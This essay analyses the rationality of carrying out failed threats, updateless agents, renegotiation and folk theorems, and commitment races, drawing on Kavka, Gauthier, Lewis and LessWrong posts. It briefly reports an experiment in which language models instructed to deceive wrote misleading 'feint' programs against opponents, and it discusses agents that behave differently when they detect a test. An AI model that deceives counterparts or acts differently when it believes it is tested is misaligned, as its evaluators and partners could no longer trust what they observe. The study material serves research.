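In a setup by Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, two agents about to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma together watch a simulation of themselves playing it. The simulated agents have also watched a simulation, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the simulator does not run another simulation, and the agents at that level must act without having watched one. Payoffs depend only on what the real agents do, but no agent can tell whether it is real. If simulated agents never watched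 simulations, agents who had watched one would know that they were real and would defect.

With nested simulations, an agent that is about to act has only a 1% chance of being real. If it is real, it gains 1 by defecting. Otherwise, the agents one level up see the defection and can respond to it. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which δ is the probability of running each further simulation. The folk theorem therefore applies, and in the example permanent punishment sustains cooperation when δ is at least 1/3.

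But the equivalence means that renegotiation is a problem here too. If two agents have just watched one of them defect in a simulation and can talk before they act, they have the same reason to overlook the defection as players in a repeated game do. Simulation lets them see how an agent responds to a defection, but it deters defection only if the agent responds by punishing it.

Simulation can, however, give an updating agent a reason to punish. Return to Hanson's case, and suppose that A may simulate B's reaction before deciding whether to cheat. B sees that A has cheated but doesn't know whether this is real or part of A's simulation. Let s be the probability that B is in the simulation. If so, punishing deters the real A and saves the real B a loss of 3. If not, punishing costs 1. B should punish when

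3s > 1 − s,

that is, when s is more than 1/4, the same threshold as before. LessWrong's entry makes the corresponding point about counterfactual mugging, where an agent that thinks it may be inside the predictor's simulation can reach the updateless answer by ordinary reasoning.

This works only if a simulated B cares about the real outcome and can't tell that it is being simulated. Kovarik and colleagues discuss the objection that a capable agent might always find some experiment that reveals the simulation.

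Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, found that giving one player the ability to simulate the other can make both better off in some games and both worse off in others. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider simulations that cannot predict how the other player's random choices will turn out. Such simulations help in no game where the simulated player's action can depend on what the simulating player does.

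Punishment has this form, since B reacts to what A has done. Still, the result may do little to weaken the argument for updateless punishment. "A never cheats and B always punishes" is already a Nash equilibrium of Hanson's game, so simulation does not have to create it. A still needs a reason to believe that B would punish, and even an imperfect look at B's policy could provide one.

### When a policy is only partly visible

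Real players rarely see each other's code in full. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a possibly uncertain belief about its opponent. A player has undetectable deviations if they could replace any program they submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any other action they choose. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game have the same outcomes as those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, that means mutual defection. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation.

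Threats are hard to make transparent because B's response to cheating shows only after somebody has cheated. A can test B with a pretended case, but the test is informative only if B can't tell it from a real one. If B can tell, it could punish in tests and relent in real cases. This policy deters the same people as real punishment would, but spares B the loss from punishing when somebody cheats anyway. With the numbers used above, the policy is worth −3(1 − r) instead of −4(1 − r), which is better whenever r is below 1. An updateless agent that could bluff without being found out would therefore bluff. It carries out the punishment only if the other player can find out what it would do in a real case.

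### Language models that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write such programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Reading a policy was already practical for models in 2025, so r need not be zero between agents that share their code.

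In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other for ten rounds, then rewrote them, ten times over. Each copy saw its opponent's previous program, and the programs could read each other during play. The first versions did this most, and later versions did it much less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon found that simple variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, worked nearly as well as anything else and were hard to exploit. They largely went back to punishing what an opponent had done, as players do in an ordinary repeated game, instead of what its code showed it would do. The programs could not negotiate after a defection, so the experiment did not test whether they would hold to a punishment that both sides wanted to cancel.

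Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some of the models to deceive their opponents when that was useful. Only these models often wrote feints, programs meant mainly to mislead their readers, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents. In a simulation of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where more successful types multiplied, the population could settle into either cooperative agents or deceptive ones.

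## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

An updateless agent with a suitable prior would punish because of the way it chooses, but this doesn't show that punishing is rational. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers debated whether it is rational to carry out a failed threat. They had nuclear weapons in mind, since a threat to retaliate can be well worth making even if retaliating would only kill more people.

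Ray's two-round game provides a case for comparing their answers. Two players agree to play A in the first round and B in the second, or C in the second if somebody cheated. Player 1 cheats, which leaves player 2 with 0 for the first round. As the punishment round begins, player 1 offers to start afresh and play B as if nothing had happened. Player 2's possible totals for the two rounds are

- 7 if player 1 had complied
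- 6 if they had made the modest agreement to play B twice, which needs no threat
- 3 if player 2 accepts the offer
- 1 if player 2 refuses and both play C.

### Kavka's paradoxes

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. A bluff would probably leak out, so the nation has to actually intend to retaliate. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation knows it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. We normally judge an intention by the act intended, because an intention usually matters only through that act. A deterrent intention also affects what the other side does, and if it works, the act never happens.

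Kavka is mainly concerned with morality, but the same puzzle arises for self-interest. A small country may deter an invasion by being disposed to resist, even if resistance would be suicidal.

His second paradox is that a rational and good agent can't form the intention to retaliate, however useful it would be. A rational intention to do something has to come from the agent's view of the reasons for doing it. Someone who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating can vow to do it, but that is only trying to form the intention. To succeed, they would have to make themselves into someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. The third paradox is that a good person may therefore have a duty to corrupt themselves.

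Applied to self-interest, this reasoning implies that player 2 should accept the offer. Player 2 would have done better as someone who refuses, but knew all along that accepting would yield 3 and refusing only 1, and so could not sincerely intend to refuse. Kavka notes that a defender can instead leave retaliation to a machine or to someone known to be vengeful. He could see an updateless agent as such a machine, which is worth building even though its behaviour after a failed threat is irrational.

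### Gauthier's first answer and Lewis's reply

David Gauthier shares Kavka's premise that nobody can rationally intend what they know would be irrational to do. Kavka infers that a rational agent can't form the intention to retaliate. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier argues instead that if forming the intention has the highest expected utility, then forming it is rational, and so carrying it out must be rational too.

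Gauthier argues that it can be rational to carry out a threat that has failed. Put like that, the claim sounds like wishful thinking, as MacIntosh (1991) remarks in *Retaliation Rationalized* while reconstructing the argument. Gauthier supports it by comparing two kinds of agent. One picks the best action at every choice and therefore can't make a credible threat. The other picks the disposition with the best expected results and then acts on it. The second agent does better, and Gauthier holds that its actions are rational because the disposition is. They remain rational after the threat fails, provided nothing else has changed, because the agent allowed for possible failure when choosing the disposition.

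On this view, player 2 should refuse the offer if the threat was worth making, which it was if player 1 seemed more than 5/6 likely to comply. A player who made the agreement on those odds goes through with C, and so does an updateless player with the same prior.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, admires most of Gauthier's paper but rejects his claim that it is inconsistent to accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis sees no inconsistency because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two acts, and he judges each on its own merits. The sad part, he says, is that the act one should perform may cause the one that one shouldn't. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sides with Gauthier, arguing that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

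For Lewis, then, player 2 was right to adopt a real intention to refuse but would now be wrong to act on it. An updateless agent chooses only a policy, so it never separately considers whether to act on the intention. This doesn't refute Lewis, who can grant that it is rational to become such an agent and still say that it acts irrationally whenever its threats fail. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, likewise argues that a disposition to fulfil threats can be rational to acquire but irrational to act on.

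Lewis considers one way to defend Gauthier. Intending to retaliate requires some desire that would move a person to do it, so anyone who acquired the intention would satisfy a desire of their own by retaliating. Lewis replies that this is rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire conflicts with all their others. MacIntosh is more sympathetic and argues that people should change their preferences when doing so would better serve their present ones. A player 2 who had come to prefer punishing cheaters would certainly refuse the offer, but the offer would then no longer benefit both players, so they would have nothing to renegotiate. An updateless player, by contrast, refuses even though it still prefers 3 to 1.

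Lewis adds that the paradox disappears if retaliation serves some purpose, for instance because the defender has staked a reputation on it. The dispute therefore doesn't cover many of the punishments discussed earlier. In the one-round penance in the prisoner's dilemma, the injured player gains by punishing, and under DeMarzo's norm a player can gain by breaking a truce. The philosophers disagree only about punishments like C, where player 2 has nothing left to gain.

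### Resolute choice after the threat has failed

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* defends resolute agents, who fit their present choice to the plan they have adopted. McClennen complains in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) that on the standard theory of rational choice a rule can never be more than a "maxim", so people who follow the theory must settle for a second-best outcome. In Ray's game, they get 6 each instead of the 7 that a resolute group can get.

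A later essay by McClennen in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection written for Gauthier, takes Pareto optimality as the aim and argues that reaching it requires resolute commitment to rules. For player 2, this aim supports different choices at different times. Before play begins, the agreement with the threat is better for both players than the modest one. After the breach, B is better for both than C. A resolute player 2 sticks to the comparison made at the start and so refuses the offer.

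An updateless player also refuses, but it doesn't need to have adopted a plan. In counterfactual mugging, Vladimir Nesov's coin bet, an agent may first hear of the bet when the predictor asks for the $100. It hasn't adopted a plan, so resolute choice gives it no reason to pay. An updateless agent pays anyway, because the best policy under its prior includes paying. Gauthier's 1984 argument has the same limit as McClennen's, since it depends on an intention or disposition that the agent actually adopted.

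The main objection to all three views is that refusing gains player 2 nothing, because it can't change what player 1 did in the first round. Resolute players do better on average, but player 2 already knows that this threat has failed.

MacIntosh reports that Mark Vorobej turned the objection against Gauthier's own theory. Before an attack, it is best to be disposed to retaliate, but afterwards it is best not to be, so an agent that acts on the best disposition should switch. Gauthier had answered in advance that recalculating counts the failure twice, because the agent already allowed for it in the original choice. MacIntosh is not persuaded, because deterrence was still possible when the agent first did the calculation and no longer is.

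An updateless agent escapes Vorobej's argument because it still gives full weight to the possibility that player 1 complies, even after player 1 has cheated. But Vorobej and MacIntosh could reply that this is a mistake. They think an agent should choose its disposition by what the disposition can still achieve, and the updateless rule simply contradicts that view.

### Why a failed threat differs from a promise

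Gauthier eventually accepted part of the objection. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he still thinks that it can be rational to do something because one committed oneself to it. But when the time comes, the agent keeps the commitment only if its life will then go at least as well as it would have gone had it never made the commitment. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and the agent does whatever is now best.

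An agent deciding whether to keep a commitment should compare it with having made no commitment, not with the best commitment it could have made. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If the buyer felt free to withhold payment because the offer was too generous, nobody would want to deal with them. The buyer should pay as long as the purchase was worth at least $100 to them.

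Most promises pass this test and most threats fail it. Gauthier illustrates the difference with two stories about neighbouring farmers. In the first, one farmer's crops ripen a week before the other's, and the first farmer gets help by promising to return it. In the second, the neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. One wants to stop contributing, and the other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. Each story has three possible outcomes, ranked here from the point of view of the farmer who makes the commitment:

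| | Promise to return help | Threat to abandon the lane |
|---|---|---|
| When it falls due | after the neighbour has helped | after the neighbour has stopped contributing |
| Result of carrying it out | both get help (second best) | nobody maintains the lane (worst) |
| Result of never having made it | both harvest alone (worst) | the farmer maintains the lane alone (second best) |

A person has to keep a promise once it has worked, but has to carry out a threat only if it has failed. The farmer who has to return the help has learned nothing that casts doubt on the promise, but the farmer who has to abandon the lane has learned that the threat was a mistake, however reasonable it looked at the time. Gauthier says that this knowledge undermines his own earlier defence of deterrence.

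The same test explains Gauthier's answer to Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich scholar will pay someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make them ill for a day, and they get the money whether or not they drink it. Gauthier says they should drink it, because they end up better off than if they had never formed the intention. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

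Player 2, by contrast, gets 1 by carrying out the threat and would have had 6 without making it. So player 2 should accept the offer and take 3. A rational player 2 would have foreseen this and been unable to make the threat sincerely, which leaves only the modest agreement. Gauthier thus agrees with Kavka about this threat, although they disagree about the toxin puzzle.

The test can also rule out useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 and a neighbour gets 9 if the neighbour doesn't help. If both help, the neighbour gets 10, and the farmer gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The farmer finds out which only after the neighbour has helped. A farmer who would return the help in either case can expect

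0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4.

But in the unlucky case, keeping the promise leaves the farmer with 0 instead of 5, so under the test the farmer would break it. The neighbour gets nothing if the farmer doesn't return the help, so the neighbour expects only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping, which is less than 9. The neighbour therefore doesn't help, and the farmer is left with 5. An updateless farmer would keep the promise even when unlucky. If the neighbour knew this, they would help, and the farmer could expect 6.4.

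### Threats that belong to a policy

Gauthier recovers some of what the test gives up by applying it to policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating may lose money in a particular case, but the firm should compare its position with what it would have been without the policy. If the policy has left it better off overall, it should retaliate.

Suppose player 2 plays Ray's game once with each of ten partners and makes the agreement with the threat every time. If nine comply and one cheats, carrying out the threat gives a total of

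9 × 7 + 1 = 64,

which is more than the 60 from ten modest agreements. Player 2 should then refuse the cheater's offer. If two cheat, punishing both gives a total of 58. The policy has now turned out worse than having none, and the test no longer supports punishing both. An updateless player that expected nine in ten to comply would punish both cheaters anyway. It judges the policy by the odds it started with, whereas Gauthier's player also takes account of how things went.

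In a long repeated game, a player can also count the cooperation that the threat has already produced. Suppose the game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, the punishment is permanent mutual defection, and without the threat both players would always have defected and earned 0. If player 1 cheats in the first round, carrying out the threat gives player 2 an average of −0.1 over the whole game, so player 2 should accept an offer to restart. If they cooperate for just one round before player 1 cheats, the average is 0.11, and player 2 should refuse. Gauthier's test therefore rules out permanent punishment only for a breach in the first round. Mutual defection for up to 27 rounds, followed by lasting cooperation, passes the test even after a first-round breach.

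What no policy can include, in Gauthier's view, is an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would cost more to carry out than the whole policy could ever gain. Suppose a threat brings a benefit of 1 and works 999 times in 1,000, but costs 500 when it fails. Its expected value is

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500 = 0.499.

An updateless agent that could not bluff would make this threat if it had no better option, and would carry it out if the threat failed. Gauthier's agent can't sincerely make the threat unless the rest of its policy is worth more than 500. Gauthier admits that such a threat might be the only thing that would save the agent from serious misfortune. But he argues that no account of rationality can guarantee the choice that looks best from every point in time, and he doesn't think an agent should persist in a course that it can see is leading to disaster.

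## How much cooperation returns if punishments are never cancelled

Philosophers disagree about whether a player should carry out a failed threat, but few deny that a player known to do so could make better agreements. How much this helps depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, refusing to renegotiate gains patient players nothing, because penance that benefits the injured player already supports every payoff pair in V*. Refusing does help in the modified stone-scissors-paper game, where Farrell and Maskin showed that players who renegotiate freely get only 1/3 each.

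### Who has to refuse

Suppose the stone-scissors-paper players take turns winning, so that their payoffs alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If either player departs from the schedule, both pick at random in every later round, which gives each an expected payoff of 1/3 per round.

The player who wins the current round averages

(1 − δ)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + δ),

and the player who loses it averages δ/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, these come to about 0.53 and 0.47.

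Only the player who is due to lose has a reason to cheat. That player knows what the other will pick and can pick whatever beats it, for 1 now and 1/3 in every later round. Cheating doesn't pay when

δ/(1 + δ) ≥ (1 − δ) + δ/3.

This simplifies to 2δ² + 2δ ≥ 3, which holds when δ is at least about 0.823. With δ = 0.9, a cheater gets 0.4 instead of 0.47.

Once somebody has cheated, the punishment is worth 1/3 to each player. Going back to taking turns is worth 0.53 to whoever wins first and 0.47 to the other, so both want to cancel the punishment. If they were sure to cancel it, a cheater would get at least 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.47, or about 0.53, and the agreement would fail.

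But both players must agree to cancel a punishment. Suppose player 1 cheats, and player 2 refuses to forgive and keeps picking each option with probability 1/3. Whatever player 1 picks, player 1 then wins, loses or ties with probability 1/3 each, for an average payoff of 1/3. So one player who refuses to forgive is enough to deter the other. In any two-player game, one player can hold the other to the minimax payoff without help, although doing so may lower the punisher's own payoff far more than it does here.

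Player 2's refusal doesn't protect player 1, though. If player 1 forgives everything, player 2 will cheat whenever they are due to lose, and player 1 will never win a round. If player 1 foresees this, they do better to pick at random from the start, and both players get 1/3. So player 2 benefits from being unbending only if they are unbending about both players' cheating. A player who would keep up the punishment even after their own cheating can sustain the turn-taking alone, if the other player knows this about them.

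### When refusing is in one agent's own interest

An agent that chooses only its own policy will choose to refuse if refusing is worth more to it ex ante than relenting. The threshold from Hanson's case applies here too. If the agent loses L from a breach and a further c from punishing it, refusing has to deter more than c/(L + c) of would-be cheaters.

Let δ = 0.9 and let player 2 be due to win the first round, so that player 2 averages 0.526 if player 1 complies. Suppose that player 1 cheats once but would honour a truce in which player 2 wins the next round. Forgiving is then worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 to player 2, and refusing is worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The breach costs player 2 about 0.053 and the punishment another 0.174, so refusing is the better policy if it deters more than

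0.174 / (0.053 + 0.174) ≈ 0.77

of would-be cheaters. A shorter punishment lowers this figure. Six rounds of random play are enough to make cheating unprofitable, if the players then go back to taking turns and the cheater loses first. They cost player 2 only 0.081, and the threshold falls to 0.61.

These figures assume that the cheater will honour the truce. A cheater who knows that player 2 always forgives would cheat at every opportunity and leave player 2 with nothing, whereas random play yields 1/3. Refusing a truce with such a cheater is better even after the cheating has happened, so any sensible player would refuse without a prior policy. An agent's policy of refusing matters only when forgiving once would restore cooperation.

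### Separate policies and a joint policy

Two agents can each be updateless without forming an updateless group. Each picks the policy that is best for itself, given its prior beliefs about what the other will do. If each believes that the other will pick at random forever, then picking at random forever is a best policy for both. They get 1/3 each, and sticking to their policies doesn't help them because they have no agreement to enforce.

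A group that chose one joint policy would compare whole pairs of strategies and would never settle for 1/3 each when 1/2 each is available. If the joint policy controlled every move, the group wouldn't need threats, because no player could cheat. The players would then take turns however impatient they were. Separate players can't sustain turn-taking at δ = 0.5, because the player due to lose gets 1/3 by complying and 2/3 by cheating.

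The group that economists call dynamically inconsistent lies in between. Its members decide separately whether to cheat, but decide together whether to cancel the punishment. If such a group kept to its best plan, it would still need a δ of at least 0.823 to sustain the turn-taking, and its members would still have to agree on who wins first. But it wouldn't choose a plan that all of them dislike.

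Copies of one agent come close to choosing jointly. In the prisoner's dilemma, an updateless agent that knows it is facing a copy knows that they share a policy, so it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection. To take turns at stone-scissors-paper, two copies need something to tell them apart, such as the labels "player 1" and "player 2", so that their shared policy can prescribe a different move for each. An updateless copy judges that policy as it would have before learning its label, so it counts both players' payoffs.

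An agent's refusal to renegotiate is linked to a stranger's only if the two reason in much the same way. If they don't, refusing helps only if the stranger can find out about it and responds.

### Leaving the punishment to others

In a larger group, one member can block a cancellation that requires everyone's agreement, but often can't inflict the punishment alone. *When Punishment Pays*, an article on the evolution of cooperation, explains that reciprocity works well in pairs but breaks down in larger groups, because withholding cooperation from one defector also hurts everybody else. A penalty aimed only at the defector avoids this, but the punisher still gives something up while the whole group shares the benefit, so each member would rather let another do it. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, call people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others "second-order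 free riders".

An updateless agent can be one of them. Let p be the probability that its own willingness to punish makes the difference between a breach and no breach, and let q be the probability that somebody cheats anyway. The willingness is worth having when

pL > qc.

With a single punisher, p is r and q is 1 − r, which gives the earlier threshold. In a group where ten members could punish and any five are enough to deter a cheater, a member who is sure that the other nine will punish has a p of 0, and its best policy is to leave the punishing to them. All ten may reason this way, and then nobody punishes. Ten copies of one agent would avoid this, because each knows that if it doesn't punish, the others won't either.

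In folk theorems, the group also punishes those who fail to punish. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) gives each player a personal punishment. The group first holds the cheater to the minimax payoff, then moves to a path of play that is worse for the cheater than the paths used to punish anyone else. A punisher who shirks becomes the next target and ends up on the path that is worst for them. This works if no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that differ only in scale and zero point. The condition is weaker than the one Fudenberg and Maskin used for three or more players.

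Henrich and Boyd doubt that real people punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. They call the idea cogent but say it "seems like a mathematical trick". In their model, people copy whatever behavior gives the highest payoff, but also, to some extent, whatever most others do. Once nearly everybody cooperates, punishers only have to punish occasional mistakes. If each of N people fails to cooperate by mistake with probability e, and punishing one person lowers the punisher's payoff by φ, then punishers get only about N × e × φ less than people who cooperate but don't punish. With N = 20, e = 1% and φ = 1, the difference is 0.2.

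A slight tendency to copy the majority can outweigh such a small difference. If a punishment reduces its target's payoff by twice as much as it reduces the punisher's, people need to give conformity a weight of only about 0.5% when deciding what to copy, and give success the rest. Without any punishment, conformity would need a weight of more than 50% to sustain cooperation.

This supports the idea that steadfast punishment can place little burden on the punishers once it works. But people who copy the majority will also keep up a harmful norm if it is common. In Henrich and Boyd's account, cooperative norms become widespread by spreading from group to group, and punishment within each group only maintains them.

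### The whole folk theorem comes back

If two patient players never cancel the punishments their equilibrium prescribes, renegotiation rules out nothing, and they can again reach any pair of payoffs in V*. In the stone-scissors-paper game, V* contains every pair that gives each player more than 1/3 and adds up to no more than 1. The players can get 1/2 each, but they can also end up with 0.34 each. Two firms competing on quantity can again agree on a split that leaves one of them less than 1/9 of the joint profit.

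Refusing to renegotiate protects whichever equilibrium the players are in, so this result does not favour the better ones. The players may choose a good equilibrium by talking before the first round, but their later refusal does not affect that choice. With three or more players, the same holds under Abreu and colleagues' condition, provided that enough players do their share of the punishing.

### A hundred dials at 99 degrees

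The dial game, which LessWrong writers have discussed since 2023, shows how bad a protected equilibrium can be. The hundred players each set a dial and endure the average setting in degrees Celsius, so everyone would be best off if all the dials were at 30. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a LessWrong post, starts from a norm under which everyone sets 99. If anyone departs from the prescribed setting, the prescribed setting for the next round is 100. Otherwise it is 99.

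A player who lowers their setting to 30 cools the place to 98.31 degrees for one round, but the next round is then at 100 instead of 99. The player gains 0.69 and loses 1 a round later, so the norm deters this move when δ is at least 0.69, even though everyone benefits from the cooler round.

Many readers found this absurd and asked why anyone would punish such a person. One reply to *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* argues that no threat could make the punishers join in, since a player who stays at 30 never endures more than 99.3 degrees. This is right if the punishment is permanent, but wrong if it lasts one round. A punisher who sets 30 instead of 100 gains 0.7 degrees in that round, but the punishment then repeats, so the next round is at 100 degrees instead of 99. When δ is at least 0.7, each player does best to join in.

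The players' identical payoffs violate Abreu and colleagues' condition, but that needn't prevent cooperation here. Abreu and colleagues prove the condition necessary only in games where the group can't hold two players to their worst level at the same time. In this game, setting every dial to 100 holds all hundred players to their worst level at once.

*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* raises a better objection. Suppose one player sets 30 in every round, whatever the others do. The prescribed setting is then always 100, so the others have no further punishment to fear and can turn their own dials down. The stubborn player endures 99.3 degrees instead of 99 until somebody follows. With two players at 30, the temperature falls to 98.6, which is better than under the norm. One stubborn player can break the norm this way, but only if the others come to expect the stubbornness to last.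 Nash equilibrium leaves out this change in expectations because it takes everyone else's strategy as fixed.

The post then makes the norm harder to break by starting the prescribed setting lower and raising it by one degree for each player who departed in the previous round. If it starts at 89, the penalty keeps growing until 11 players have left. It then takes 16 stubborn players to get the temperature below 89, compared with two under the norm of 99. This works only if enough players keep punishing. If only 70 turn their dials up by a degree, the average rises by 0.7 degrees, which only offsets what one player gains by going from 100 to 30.

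Other commenters doubt that anyone would arrive at such a norm. One simulated players who chose among four strategies and tended to switch to those that had earned more. In all ten runs, everyone ended up at 30. But the players began with random strategies, so the simulation shows only that they don't drift into the norm. Another commenter asked how long they would take to get out if they all started there. A different reply describes a scenario in which the place was once freezing, which made 99 a sensible setting, and the players had no way to discuss it as conditions changed.

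The hundred players in the dial game would do better if they could renegotiate. They all have the same payoff, so a round at 100 is worse for everyone than a round at 99, and they would cancel it. They would cancel every other punishment for the same reason. With no punishment to fear, each player would set 30. The same argument leaves the stone-scissors-paper players with 1/3 each. In both games renegotiation leaves only the one-round equilibrium, but in the dial game that equilibrium is the best possible outcome.

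Ali and Liu get the same answer for games of common interest without assuming that players can rewrite the whole plan. Their players can act together for one round but can't change what they all expect afterwards. In the dial game, let T be the highest average temperature under any plan that no group would depart from. All the players could set 30 now and face at worst T from the next round on. They will do this unless

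T ≤ (1 − δ) × 30 + δT,

which means that T is at most 30.

Their protection depends on their interests being completely identical. In one of Ali and Liu's examples, two players get 1 each from the best outcome and 0 each from every other outcome but one, which gives player 1 slightly less than 0 and player 2 slightly more. With that small difference, a norm can again split the players by threatening only one of them, and so hold them close to 0 even if they are patient. Under Farrell and Maskin's strong test, these two players would still get 1 each, since they could agree to replace the norm itself.

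The table sets the two games side by side for patient players:

| | Stone-scissors-paper | Dials |
|---|---|---|
| Players who renegotiate freely | 1/3 each | 30 degrees |
| Separate players who never renegotiate | from 1/3 each up to a total of 1 | from 30 to just under 99.3 degrees |
| A group with one joint policy | a total of 1 | 30 degrees |

Whether updateless players would be trapped at 99 degrees depends on their priors. No player has a reason of its own to deter others from turning down a dial. In the formula for the threshold, L is negative because the "breach" makes the punisher better off, so no amount of deterrence could justify punishing. An updateless agent would obey the norm only if its prior was that the others would punish it for disobeying. A hundred strangers with that prior would all set their dials to 99. If each also expected the others to reject any proposal to stop,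 a player who accepted one alone would only bring on another round at 100, so all of them would reject it and the expectation would be correct. If the hundred players were copies of one agent and knew it, they would set their dials to 30 in the first round.

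## The view that agents who never relent can be exploited

Refusing to renegotiate keeps bad agreements in place as well as good ones, and critics argue that it does harm even when the agreement is good. An unrelenting player may punish somebody who did nothing wrong, or meet an opponent who is just as unrelenting. It may also have chosen its policy before it knew enough to choose well.

### False alarms

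Now suppose that the players in the prisoner's dilemma can no longer observe each other's choices and see only a public signal after each round. The signal always reports real cheating, but it also reports cheating in 5% of the rounds in which both cooperated. It doesn't identify the cheater, so nobody knows who should do penance. The players agree to respond to each report with T rounds of mutual defection, during which they ignore further reports, and then to cooperate again.

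Let V be a player's average payoff at the start of a cooperative round. That round pays 2. With probability 0.95 there is no report, and the game from the next round on is worth V again. With probability 0.05 the players first go through T rounds at 0, and the game is worth only δᵀV. So

V = (1 − δ) × 2 + δ(0.95V + 0.05δᵀV).

With δ = 0.9, this gives

V = 0.2 / (0.145 − 0.045 × 0.9ᵀ).

A player who cheats gets 3 and is certain to trigger the punishment, so cheating is worth 0.3 + 0.9ᵀ⁺¹V.

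| Rounds of punishment | Cooperating | Cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.79 |
| Permanent | 1.38 | 0.30 |

One round of punishment is enough to deter cheating, and each further round only increases the harm from false alarms. Under permanent punishment, the first false alarm ends cooperation for good, after 20 rounds on average.

The players can do slightly better still, averaging 1.95, if they toss a public coin after each report and punish only about 60% of the time. If they punished less often than that, players would gain by cheating.

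But lighter punishment isn't always better when some evidence is stronger than other evidence. Suppose honest play produces a clear report 1% of the time and a faint one 4% of the time, while cheating produces a clear report 60% of the time and a faint one the other 40%. The players do best if they ignore faint reports and answer every clear one with a full round of defection, which gives them 1.98. The economist David Pearce made this point about cartels in 1992, in a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). Firms that punish more lightly over a wider range of suspicious prices usually do worse, because using the wider range makes it harder to tell good behaviour from bad.

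*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) gives the classic model of punishment set off by noise. The firms in a cartel can't see each other's output, only the market price, which also depends on random demand. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger price, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time. In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every price war is set off by low demand, and all the firms know this.

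In one illustration, the firms see prices weekly, each normal week has a 2.5% chance of triggering a price war, and each war lasts ten weeks. The firms have about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars. According to Green and Porter, these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight industry of the 1880s.

Green and Porter argue that if the firms ignored a low price because they knew nobody had cheated, it would no longer be profitable for any of them to hold back output in normal times. An updateless agent would reason the same way about its own policy. But Green and Porter's argument covers only firms acting alone. No firm gains by ending its part in the price war while the others continue, but all of them would gain by calling it off together.

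In the prisoner's dilemma, when both players know that a report was false, carrying out a one-round punishment is worth 0.9 × 1.91 = 1.72 to each of them, and skipping it is worth 1.91 if cooperation then continues. But if they were always going to skip the punishment, each would gain by cheating, and cooperation would fail. The best plan to make in advance is therefore to punish lightly, even though this only ever punishes innocent players. An updateless agent can choose this mild punishment in advance and still refuse to cancel it later.

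That answers the objection from mistakes, as long as the agent's prior allows for false alarms. An agent certain that the signal never errs expects 2 whether punishment lasts one round or forever, so it may choose permanent punishment.

### Cheating regardless

In Hanson's case, where B must decide whether to punish A for cheating, Dai warned that A could resolve to cheat no matter what B does. A would expect B to predict this and see that punishing is useless.

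Suppose that cheating raises A's payoff by 3 and lowers B's by 3, and that punishment lowers A's payoff by 5 and B's by 1. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B punishes cheating | B relents |
|---|---|---|
| **A cheats only if B would relent** | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| **A cheats regardless** | −2, −4 | 3, −3 |

A does best to let itself be deterred if B is sure to punish, and B does best to relent if A is sure to cheat, so "never cheat, always punish" and "always cheat, never punish" are both Nash equilibria. Committing to punish therefore helps B only if A hasn't already committed to cheating. If both have committed, A cheats and B punishes, which is the worst outcome for both.

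One could choose between these equilibria by requiring subgame perfection, which rules out B's punishment because carrying it out would also hurt B. But Dai conceded that this criterion no longer seems reasonable for updateless agents and that it is unclear what should replace it. So updatelessness makes the good equilibrium possible but doesn't ensure that the players reach it.

### Commitment races

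*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what may happen when both sides see this. It considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their present incentives came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Whichever of them commits first can largely control the others, so each wants to commit as early as possible.

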